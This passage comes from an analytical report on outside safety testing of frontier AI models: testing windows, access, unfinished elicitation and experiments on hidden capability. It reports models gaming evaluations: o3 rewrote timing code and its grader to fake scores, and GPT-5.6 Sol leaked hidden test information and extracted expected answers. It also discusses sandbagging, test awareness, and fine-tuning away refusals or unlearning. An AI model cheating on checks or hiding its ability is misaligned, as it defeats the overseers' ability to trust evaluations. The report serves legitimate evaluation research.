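Access also differed between testers of the same model. METR had access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Apollo did not. Apollo therefore had to compare GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.5 when it measured how often Astra mentioned being tested. Apollo could see Astra's reasoning for two of its three days with the model.

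AISI also had Astra's raw reasoning, but for its cyber tests it had intended to rely on the summaries of reasoning that ordinary users see. OpenAI reports that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, so the interface limited even a tester with unusually good access to the model.

#### Information from the developer

OpenAI also answered METR's questions about how it had trained and used its models. METR sent its checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 5, 2025, and received answers to the most critical parts on November 10, four days before it sent its draft. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. For its assessment, METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

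For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers and a guide to help outside assessors set up Codex, its scaffold for coding agents. Testers still need time to find out whether the developer's scaffold suits their own tasks, which may be quite different from the work the developer built it for.

#### Fine-tuning and internals

METR's list of what it received for GPT-5.6 Sol does not include access to fine-tune the model or view its internal activations. OpenAI's account of the outside tests on Astra does not mention either kind of access, though OpenAI may have granted more under confidentiality agreements.

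OpenAI uses the term "grey-box" for the access it gave four private companies to attack Astra's safeguards. Through a special interface, the companies could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request, whereas ordinary users cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped them. But the interface let the companies see into the safeguards and not into the model, so this is not grey-box access in the usual sense.

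OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's test results are a lower bound, and that more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other scaffolds could reveal abilities that neither OpenAI nor its partners found in testing.

### What testers told the press

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and the cuts affected both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week. The word "reckless" in the headline of City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* came from a current tester, who thought that more capable models called for more caution.

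The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two complaints about OpenAI's testing besides the time allowed. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse with specially fine-tuned versions of its models, but the Financial Times reported that the company had done so only for older, less capable ones. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company later changed. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. On fine-tuning, it said that there was no standard requirement and that it documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

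Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that a tester has already built. It helps much less with elicitation, where staff have to read failed runs and decide what to change. OpenAI's claim about checkpoints is plausible for late checkpoints, but outsiders cannot verify it without testing both versions. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months later showed that even a checkpoint labelled final could need a second round of tests.

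METR's evaluation of o3 took 15 days or three weeks, so the Financial Times report on o3 does not describe every tester's experience. Both accounts can be true, because the newspaper's sources included staff and other groups who may have had less time than METR.

In July 2026, testers made a similar complaint to Axios. Some said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also had to deal with the shared, rate-limited connection, and the computing power needed for larger tests was making them too expensive. Axios did not say which models or developers the complaints about time concerned, so they can't be matched to particular entries in the table.

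OpenAI's account of the Astra tests two months later fits the complaint about time but not the one about rate limits. Apollo had three days, with high-throughput access for two of them. In one simulated research task, it collected 10,000 ordinary runs and 20,000 control runs, or about seven a minute if spread over three full days. Apollo had plenty of capacity for repeated runs but little time to study the results and design new tests in response.

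### Whether the windows have shrunk

The claim that testing fell from six months to a few days depends heavily on GPT-4, and the two figures do not measure the same thing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. The passage Chen quotes does not give how long any one expert had access. The six months covers a whole testing programme, in which different people may have worked at different times on different versions, while the figures of six or seven days for METR cover one organization's time with one checkpoint.

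The reported length of a test can depend heavily on what is counted. Red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, had access to various snapshots of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI released the model on May 13, so they had roughly two and a half months before release and continued for weeks afterwards. By this measure, GPT-4o had a far longer test than o1-preview did four months later. The gap might have been much smaller if OpenAI had published only the time that one group spent on the last snapshot.

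Following one tester and one developer over time gives a fairer comparison. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It spent 15 days or three weeks on o3 that April, and three weeks on GPT-5 that summer. METR's time with OpenAI's models more than tripled in a year, and the Financial Times published its report in the middle of this increase.

METR's time then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR considered that model a small step beyond GPT-5 and could reuse much of its earlier work, so a shorter test may have been reasonable. That test is the last in the series with a public length. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no length. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has no entry for GPT-6 Astra and gives no length for METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

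Testing time for Anthropic's models does not show a steady decline either. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and then three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI had a week with each of the two Opus models. AISI's reduction from eight days to three working days is the clearest documented cut by one developer to one tester, but it is a comparison of only two models, released less than three months apart. Apollo had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three days with GPT-6 Astra, but those models came from different developers.

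All of these series are also incomplete. Chen lists only models with a published test duration and notes that many others had outside tests of undisclosed length. METR is overrepresented relative to its share of all testing because it regularly describes its access. Confidentiality agreements also limit what testers disclose. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it published on GPT-5.6 Sol, although it says the review did not change its conclusions.

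The missing figures could bias the record either way. Testers who feel rushed have a reason to mention how little time they had, which would make the published windows shorter than average, while developers have a reason to publish generous windows and leave out short ones, which would make them longer. Some disclosures are only partial. In the case of AISI's time with Astra, OpenAI's card attributes the limited depth of AISI's analysis to limited testing time but does not give the number of days.

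The evidence that outside testers usually get two weeks or less is therefore stronger than the evidence that testing windows have shrunk continuously since 2023. Windows were already about a week in late 2024. METR's grew longer until mid-2025, and the few lengths published for 2026 range from three days to about a week. The 2026 figures are consistent with what testers told Axios, but there are too few to show how common the shorter windows have become.

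Even if testing windows stayed the same length, testers could do less testing in them as models take on longer tasks. In the earlier example of a tester with 150 tasks and sole use of the connection, one full pass took 22.5 hours at 3 million tokens per run. If every run used METR's budget of 32 million tokens, the pass would take ten days. METR found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million tokens for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a pass with 5 million tokens per run would take 37.5 hours. However, a tester needs trial runs with larger budgets to learn that 5 million tokens is enough.

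Adding connections or staff also cannot shorten some long tasks. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a web browser, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A three-day window is too short for two such 41-hour runs in sequence. A tester could start several attempts at the same time, but could not study a failed one, improve the scaffold and run the whole task again.

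Better access may have offset some of the lost testing time. In February 2025, METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and some technical context. Sixteen months later, it had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as a version without refusals, the raw reasoning and a set-up guide. Testers can achieve more in a day with that access, so counting only days would exaggerate any decline in METR's elicitation effort. For testers who received shorter windows without these additions, the loss of effort would be closer to the loss of time.

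## What testers reported leaving undone

Several outside testers have listed work they did not finish before a model's release, such as failures they had not fixed and scaffolds they had not tried. These lists help readers judge how much a low score means.

### Repairable failures in o1-preview and o1

METR's test of OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 is an early example. METR ran the model as an agent on its set of multi-step computer tasks, starting with a basic scaffold. According to OpenAI (2024), o1-preview struggled to use tools and respond to feedback in this scaffold, and it scored below public models, but it seemed better than those models at writing code in one step and making sensible plans.

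METR then adapted the scaffold to those strengths. In the new agent, o1-preview advised other models, and the agent chose among several options at each step. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model, did in the basic scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so a tester who compared all the models in one standard scaffold would have ranked o1-preview too low. However, other models did part of the new agent's work, so its score does not measure o1-preview's ability alone.

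The adapted agent also made some progress on two of seven AI research tasks. METR placed it somewhat below the best public model on these, but the speed of OpenAI's interface made the comparison imprecise.

METR concluded that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and METR thought that only a small proportion of o1-preview's remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. It expected more computing per task, or a little fine-tuning, to bring out more ability.

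METR staff said the improvement had taken only a few days of human effort. At that pace, the score showed no sign of levelling off. A METR researcher later said that new scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release, although better scaffolding had not produced any groundbreaking advance.

Apollo Research tested the same two models for the abilities that scheming requires, using what OpenAI's system card calls "basic agents with modest capability elicitation effort". It found that o1-preview could scheme in simple ways that are easy to see in its output. Apollo's staff did not believe that the model could scheme well enough to cause a catastrophe, but they called this a subjective belief and said that their tests were not designed to rule it out. Apollo therefore relied on expert judgement, whereas METR had declined to give an upper bound.

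METR had a similar experience when it tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, the full version of the model. In its January 2025 update, METR reported that a scaffold built for o1 did better than the one it had started with.

A commentator and a METR researcher disagreed about how much further o1's score could have risen. The commentator argued that if 70% of the failures were spurious, fixing even some of them would be a large improvement. The researcher agreed that o1's capabilities were hard to bound, but replied that METR defined spurious failures broadly. In experiments with earlier models, about half of such failures had been fixable with little effort.

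To see what these two figures would imply, suppose a model fails 60 of 100 runs. If 70% of the failures are spurious and testers can easily fix half of those, they can repair 21 runs. If the model succeeds on all 21, its score rises from 40% to 61%. But a repaired run only gives the model a fair chance at the task, and if it succeeds on a third of them, the score rises to 47%. Testers who count spurious failures can therefore estimate the most that easy repairs could add, but they have to make the repairs to learn the actual gain.

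### The joint US-UK test of o1

Two government institutes, US AISI (the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor) and UK AISI, also tested o1 before its release, in a limited period of access. Their report describes the work in unusual detail (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, mostly with a simple scaffold that executed one command at a time.

Staff ran trial tasks, fixed the problems they found and then ran the full tests. Some problems remained, so they repeated all three steps. The version of o1 they tested also made errors when calling tools or formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

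| Test | Institute | How scored | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for technical non-experts | UK AISI | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 79% | 90% |
| Nine machine-learning tasks | US AISI | Average progress from a baseline (0%) to the best human result (100%) | 48% | 49% |
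| Software engineering tasks | UK AISI | Average success per attempt | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK AISI | Average success per attempt | 57% | 58% |

On most of these tests, o1 did no better than models already available to the public. How reassuring that is depends on how much of o1's ability the institutes brought out. UK AISI wrote that time constraints and other limitations kept it from assessing the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities. It tried only one agent design on the cyber tasks and did not adapt it to individual tasks, though it knew of other designs that might bring out more of the model's ability.

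UK AISI put even less work into the agent for its software and reasoning tasks. Staff ran trial tasks on two other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and fixed serious errors, but did not otherwise adjust the design to raise scores. In one set of tasks, where the model had to use tools and notice if they were faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. The drop could come from o1's trouble with tool calls, but the institutes did not identify the cause. UK AISI also did not read every transcript for tasks of up to four hours, and acknowledged that formatting errors might have turned some good answers into failures.

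Other results were uncertain because each model had only ten attempts per task. o1 failed an easy cyber task called "my first pwnie" all ten times, while two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each solved it once. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail ten independent attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so this is weak evidence that o1 was worse at the task.

US AISI stopped each attempt at its hacking challenges after 100 messages. o1 kept solving more challenges as the number of messages grew, even after the other models' results had largely levelled off, so a higher limit might have raised its score more than theirs. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, which they said could make the model look weaker than it would be in real use.

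US AISI asked o1 each of 33 questions about molecular cloning 20 times and took its most frequent answer, which raised o1 to about the level of human experts. On 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, o1 with software tools was already approaching expert level. US AISI did not try the 20-answer method there because of the cost. It would have needed 12,000 answers from each model, compared with 660 for the cloning questions. With the method, US AISI might have reported expert-level performance on a second set of questions.

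The institutes' error bars show how much the average score might vary with the choice of tasks. They do not include any of these possible gains, and the institutes noted that the bars do not reflect changes in agent design. A score can therefore have a narrow error bar and still greatly underestimate what the model could do.

For future tests, the institutes recommended more time, more resources and more agent designs. They also wanted to monitor how people used the model after release, let experts work alongside it, and study whether it helped people with practical laboratory tasks. UK AISI's cyber collection needed harder tasks, since it had two at expert level and none that required a nation state's skills. The institute also ran no automated tests of social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

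A longer window would have solved only some of these problems. With more days of access to o1, staff could have tuned the agent further. They can write harder tasks before they receive any model, although UK AISI said that nation-state skills are inherently difficult to test automatically. They can observe real use only after a model is released.

### From o3 to GPT-5

METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 produced time horizons of about 1 hour 30 minutes and 1 hour 15 minutes. METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

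METR said it had used only simple scaffolds and expected the scores to rise with more elicitation effort. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the measured capabilities already exceeded both those of other public models and what METR had projected from earlier trends.

METR also found that o3 sometimes cheated, a behaviour called reward hacking. METR detected this in about 1% of all attempts, but in 5 of 24 attempts to make a program for a graphics chip run faster. In some of these, o3 altered the timing functions so that its program appeared to take almost no time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes another case, in which o3 replaced the software that graded its work with a version that always returned a perfect score.

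METR scored successful cheats as zero, which was unlikely to change o3's time horizon much as long as cheating remained rare. It was harder for METR to tell whether o3 had hidden some of its ability. METR saw no sign of this in the model's outputs, but thought that detecting it reliably would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. METR did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk, though it said that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model.

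METR had more time with GPT-5 that summer and used some of it to check whether its result was too low. *tdko's shortform*, a set of forum posts, lists GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. After reviewing the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to its checklist, METR concluded that models like GPT-5, even with further incremental development, were unlikely to pose risks by automating AI research or by copying themselves and operating outside human control.

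METR reached a firmer conclusion about GPT-5 than it had about o1-preview, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. But neither check measures how much another month of work on the scaffold would improve the model's performance.

METR could still reach a conclusion without that measurement if GPT-5 was far enough below a dangerous level. As a hypothetical example, if the danger began at a horizon of 40 hours, better elicitation would have to lengthen GPT-5's horizon more than 17-fold to overturn the conclusion. If the danger began at three hours, an increase of about a third would be enough. Unfinished work that doesn't affect the conclusion for one model can therefore change it for a stronger one.

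In November 2025, METR relied on its GPT-5 findings when it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. But METR had already warned in its *Progress Report* (2025) that extending the GPT-5 approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 but gave no formal assessment of it. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked during preliminary tests that it was being tested. Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop.

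By giving no assessment, Apollo avoided offering reassurance that its evidence could not support. If it had published scores from its usual tests and the model had behaved well, readers could not have told whether the model would do the same when it did not suspect a test. But anyone who sees Apollo's name in the system card and reads no further may still assume that the model passed.

A few more days might not have helped, because Apollo needed to design new experiments. It could have prepared some earlier, but it needed access to learn how often this model would mention being tested.

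### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR could not obtain a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often, even though METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and a version without refusals. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold.

In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could count such attempts as failures, count them as successes or leave them out, and each choice gave a very different result.

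| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of how to count cheating matters a lot. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the four tasks where it cheated gives three successes in six, or 50%. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, so it is shorter than these tasks in the first case, longer in the second and about the same length in the third.

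Each way of handling cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, although finding a hidden answer takes some skill. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work.

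Five months earlier, METR (2026) had published a warning from a main author of the time-horizon method, who thought many people overstated the precision of these measurements. The results for Sol are an extreme case. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and 270 hours was well beyond the range in which it trusted its set of tasks.

More testing time could have solved part of the problem. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so staff could have revised the instructions, closed the loopholes and run the tasks again. But they would also have needed enough long tasks to measure a model whose true time horizon might exceed the range that the existing tasks can measure reliably. Better access to Sol would not have provided those tasks, though access to its reasoning may have made the cheating easier to detect.

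METR still reached a conclusion about risk, using further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led METR to believe that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own time-horizon test contributed little to it.

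METR also put most of its effort into Sol's capabilities and less into its alignment. It was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. A later model that misbehaved less could be safer, or it could have learned to avoid detection. METR said that testers cannot tell these possibilities apart in a traditional pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

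### How much an admitted gap reveals

Testers know their own procedures, so their statements about which steps they omitted are good evidence. METR knew that its o3 scaffolds were simple, and US AISI knew that it had not asked the sequence questions 20 times. Testers' expectations about how these omissions affected the results are weaker evidence. METR had good reason to expect a higher score from o3 with better scaffolds, which had helped earlier models, but it could not say whether the time horizon would have grown by ten minutes or doubled.

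Tests with no admitted gaps are harder to interpret. Pattern Labs, a security company, also tested o3 before release. The model solved 16 of the company's 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In its summary of the work, OpenAI attributes the failures to the model's limitations, such as abandoning a strategy after a small setback, and does not mention whether a better scaffold might have prevented them. Pattern Labs may have tried hard to find one, or it may have used a basic set-up as METR did. Readers who judged tests by the number of admitted gaps would penalize the testers who explain their methods most fully.

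Testers may also have reasons to stress how much they left undone. Doing so protects them if a model later proves more dangerous than they found, and it supports requests for more time. But METR had evidence for its claim that o1-preview could do better, because it had already raised the model's score by changing the scaffold.

METR says its limited capacity can delay time-horizon measurements until well after a model's release, or lead it to skip a model. METR's list of reports has nothing between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which it evaluated in partnership with Anthropic. When METR skips a model, it publishes no list of unfinished work to alert readers to the gap.

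## Experiments on how much extra elicitation raises measured capability

Researchers measure how much extra elicitation raises a score by testing the same model with and without it. METR, AISI, OpenAI and academic groups have run such experiments on scaffolds, fine-tuning, refusals, and the number of attempts or tokens. Some experiments showed no detectable gain, while others showed that a basic test had missed most of a model's ability.

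### Scaffolds

A 2023 review, described in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that some improvements made after training raised capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, for less than 1% of the cost.

In METR's 2024 experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI's own training raised the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best agent. METR's scaffold work added only eight points, although it included training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose between possible actions. METR tentatively concluded that outsiders cannot easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. A poor choice of scaffold can easily make a model look less capable, though. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than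 METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

The eight-point gain could overstate or understate how much extra elicitation raises measured capability. METR had picked tasks of about the right difficulty for its agents, which tends to exaggerate differences between them. But it had no access to the model's weights and could fine-tune only through OpenAI's limited public service. In notes on its testing resources, METR wrote that significantly better results seemed likely with the weights or a more flexible service. METR also hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its recommended elicitation within a month, which is longer than almost every testing window on public record.

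By 2026, developers were selling elaborate scaffolds, and some readers doubted METR's results because METR did not use them. METR (2026) therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. It compared the results with those from its own general scaffolds, a simple loop called ReAct for Opus 4.5 and a more complex one called Triframe for GPT-5. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Less formal checks on three other models had not found major improvements either.

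This comparison could still have missed a moderate gain. METR had estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Running both scaffolds on the same tasks removes some of that uncertainty but probably not all of it. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply, and METR thought small changes to the prompts might improve results moderately.

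The result is good evidence that a general-purpose commercial scaffold would not have greatly changed METR's scores for these two models. It is weaker evidence about scaffolds built for one dangerous task, or about models with an unusual weakness. One such model was o1-preview, whose score METR had raised substantially in a few days.

Fixing a broken test can change a model's measured score much more than improving a sound one. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a run of GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. SecEval allowed the model five tokens per answer, but the interface rejected any limit below 16, so every request returned an error message. The scoring program treated stray letters from A to D in the error messages as answers and reported 0.3% accuracy. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

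Anyone who read a single output would have noticed this mistake, but less obvious faults take longer to find. When METR tested Claude Code and Codex, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR found these answers by reading transcripts from tasks where the commercial scaffolds had done surprisingly badly. A tester who has to choose between such checks and a better scaffold will often gain more from the checks.

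### Fine-tuning

To learn whether training can uncover an ability that prompts miss, researchers need a model with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained small open-weight models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The hidden ability is the difference between a model's scores with and without the password, and the researchers tried to recover it without using the password. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) also used password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*.

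Greenblatt and colleagues used 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 exercises in explaining faults in code, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. They split each set into training and test problems. For tasks with long answers, training on a single good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, probably because each one-letter answer carries little information.

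The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from a weaker model, scores stayed below the hidden level however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples because it rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability on programming and code faults. It did poorly on mathematics because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Testers could have the same difficulty with dangerous tasks, especially if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any person who could write the examples.

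Greenblatt and colleagues had not made their models resistant to clever prompts, so their experiment does not compare prompting with training well. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made that comparison directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove selected knowledge, in this case about hazardous biology, to one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This produced 64 versions, and they added one that other researchers had published. They then attacked each version with five methods that changed only the input and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

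The original model answered 70% of the biology questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method averaged about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest input attack raised the average to 32%, recovering about a tenth of the lost score. The strongest attack on the model's internals raised it to 61%, recovering about four-fifths.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It matched or beat a private attack from AISI, which most of the researchers could not see, on 60. The training was short, using at most 128 examples. Some of the input attacks used gradients to search for effective wording, so a black-box tester without gradients might have recovered even less.

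Che and colleagues justify their approach with the engineering principle behind the proof test. If a dangerous ability does not appear even after fine-tuning, prompts are less likely to bring it out later. Fine-tuning access could therefore make up for some of the hours and attempts that a short window rules out, provided the tester has the training examples and code ready.

Prompting can also mislead testers about whether a model is deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team built models that deliberately underperformed and another team tried to identify them. One of these models, called Cedar, improved less with better prompts than two honest models did, although the second team had expected the underperforming models to improve most. A score that barely changes when testers change the prompt is therefore poor evidence that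 they have found the model's full ability.

It is unclear how far these results apply to models that nobody has deliberately altered. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock may be a simple switch, whereas an ordinary model may underperform for more complicated reasons. They had also trained the strong ability into the model shortly before hiding it, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had been locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. An ordinary model may also fail at a task because it never learned how to do it.

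Both studies show that training can recover a hidden ability when one exists, but they do not measure how much of an ordinary model's ability a tester who can only write prompts would miss.

### Refusals and training on a developer's scale

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on harmful requests close to zero. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

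In biology, the effect of extra elicitation depended on why the model had scored low. On a set of written questions about creating biological threats, the unaltered model scored zero because it refused to answer. The fully trained version scored above the approximate expert level of 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, where refusals were not the obstacle, the model remained below the expert level of 54% even after training aimed at that skill. The researchers attributed most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser.

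Extra elicitation raised hacking scores much less. The original model had never refused those tests, so removing refusals could not help. Training on 264 challenges raised the score on professional-level problems slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trained model did not try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. On five simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints.

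Wallace and colleagues tried other methods on the hacking tasks, such as training the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible actions at each step. None added more than four percentage points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent, and further training on hacking did little to correct these weaknesses.

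A tester who could not remove refusals would have missed nearly everything on the written biology questions but almost nothing on these hacking tasks. How much helpful-only access helps therefore depends on how often the model refuses the tasks in a given test, which testers can check early by counting refusals.

The researchers also estimated what repeated attempts could achieve. They fitted the hacking results to the formula

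P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where P(k) is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, p is the chance of success in one attempt, and α describes how far the attempts differ from each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is below 1, later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes and add less. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set, far more than the 12 attempts behind their reported scores. That is an extrapolation, so the true number could be quite different.

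For two biology tests, the researchers had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This did not improve its scores, although the same technique had raised o1 to about expert level on US AISI's cloning questions. Testers therefore cannot assume that a method that worked on one test will work on another.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the experiments and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had improved results with scaffolds that divide work among several agents.

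METR reviewed the experiments and recommended changes but did not run them itself. It read an early draft, descriptions of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on an older model, o4-mini (METR, 2025). OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

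Some of the advice led to better measurements. METR asked for extra checks on the protocol test, which had overestimated performance in an earlier version, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. METR also asked to see how biology and hacking scores changed with more computing power, and OpenAI published this for one evaluation.

METR did not get a clear statement of what results would place a model in the High category. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance for biology but did not disclose them. Without those thresholds, outsiders cannot work out how much more improvement would have changed OpenAI's conclusion.

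### Tokens and attempts

The largest recent gains on hacking tasks have come from letting models work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a March 2026 experiment with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed each attempt up to 50 million tokens, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less.

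An average attempt at AISI's limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, the hypothetical tester with 150 tasks and six runs of each would spend about $9,000, which most testing organizations can afford. But if every run used the full 50 million tokens, the runs would take almost 16 days on a connection limited to 2 million tokens a minute.

A low token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long tasks take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any model needed to solve them. Across 78 of AISI's hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to human time, though with a lot of variation. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

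AISI also measured how the token cap changes a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of task on which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon on hacking tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For the most capable models, the estimate grew from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a tester can spend only 2.5 million tokens and users will spend 50 million, the tester's effort ratio for tokens is 0.05, and the tester would report about one-seventh of the horizon those users could reach with those models.

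AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that the gains continued at even larger computing budgets. AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks of 32 and 7 steps. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used, and AISI saw no plateau.

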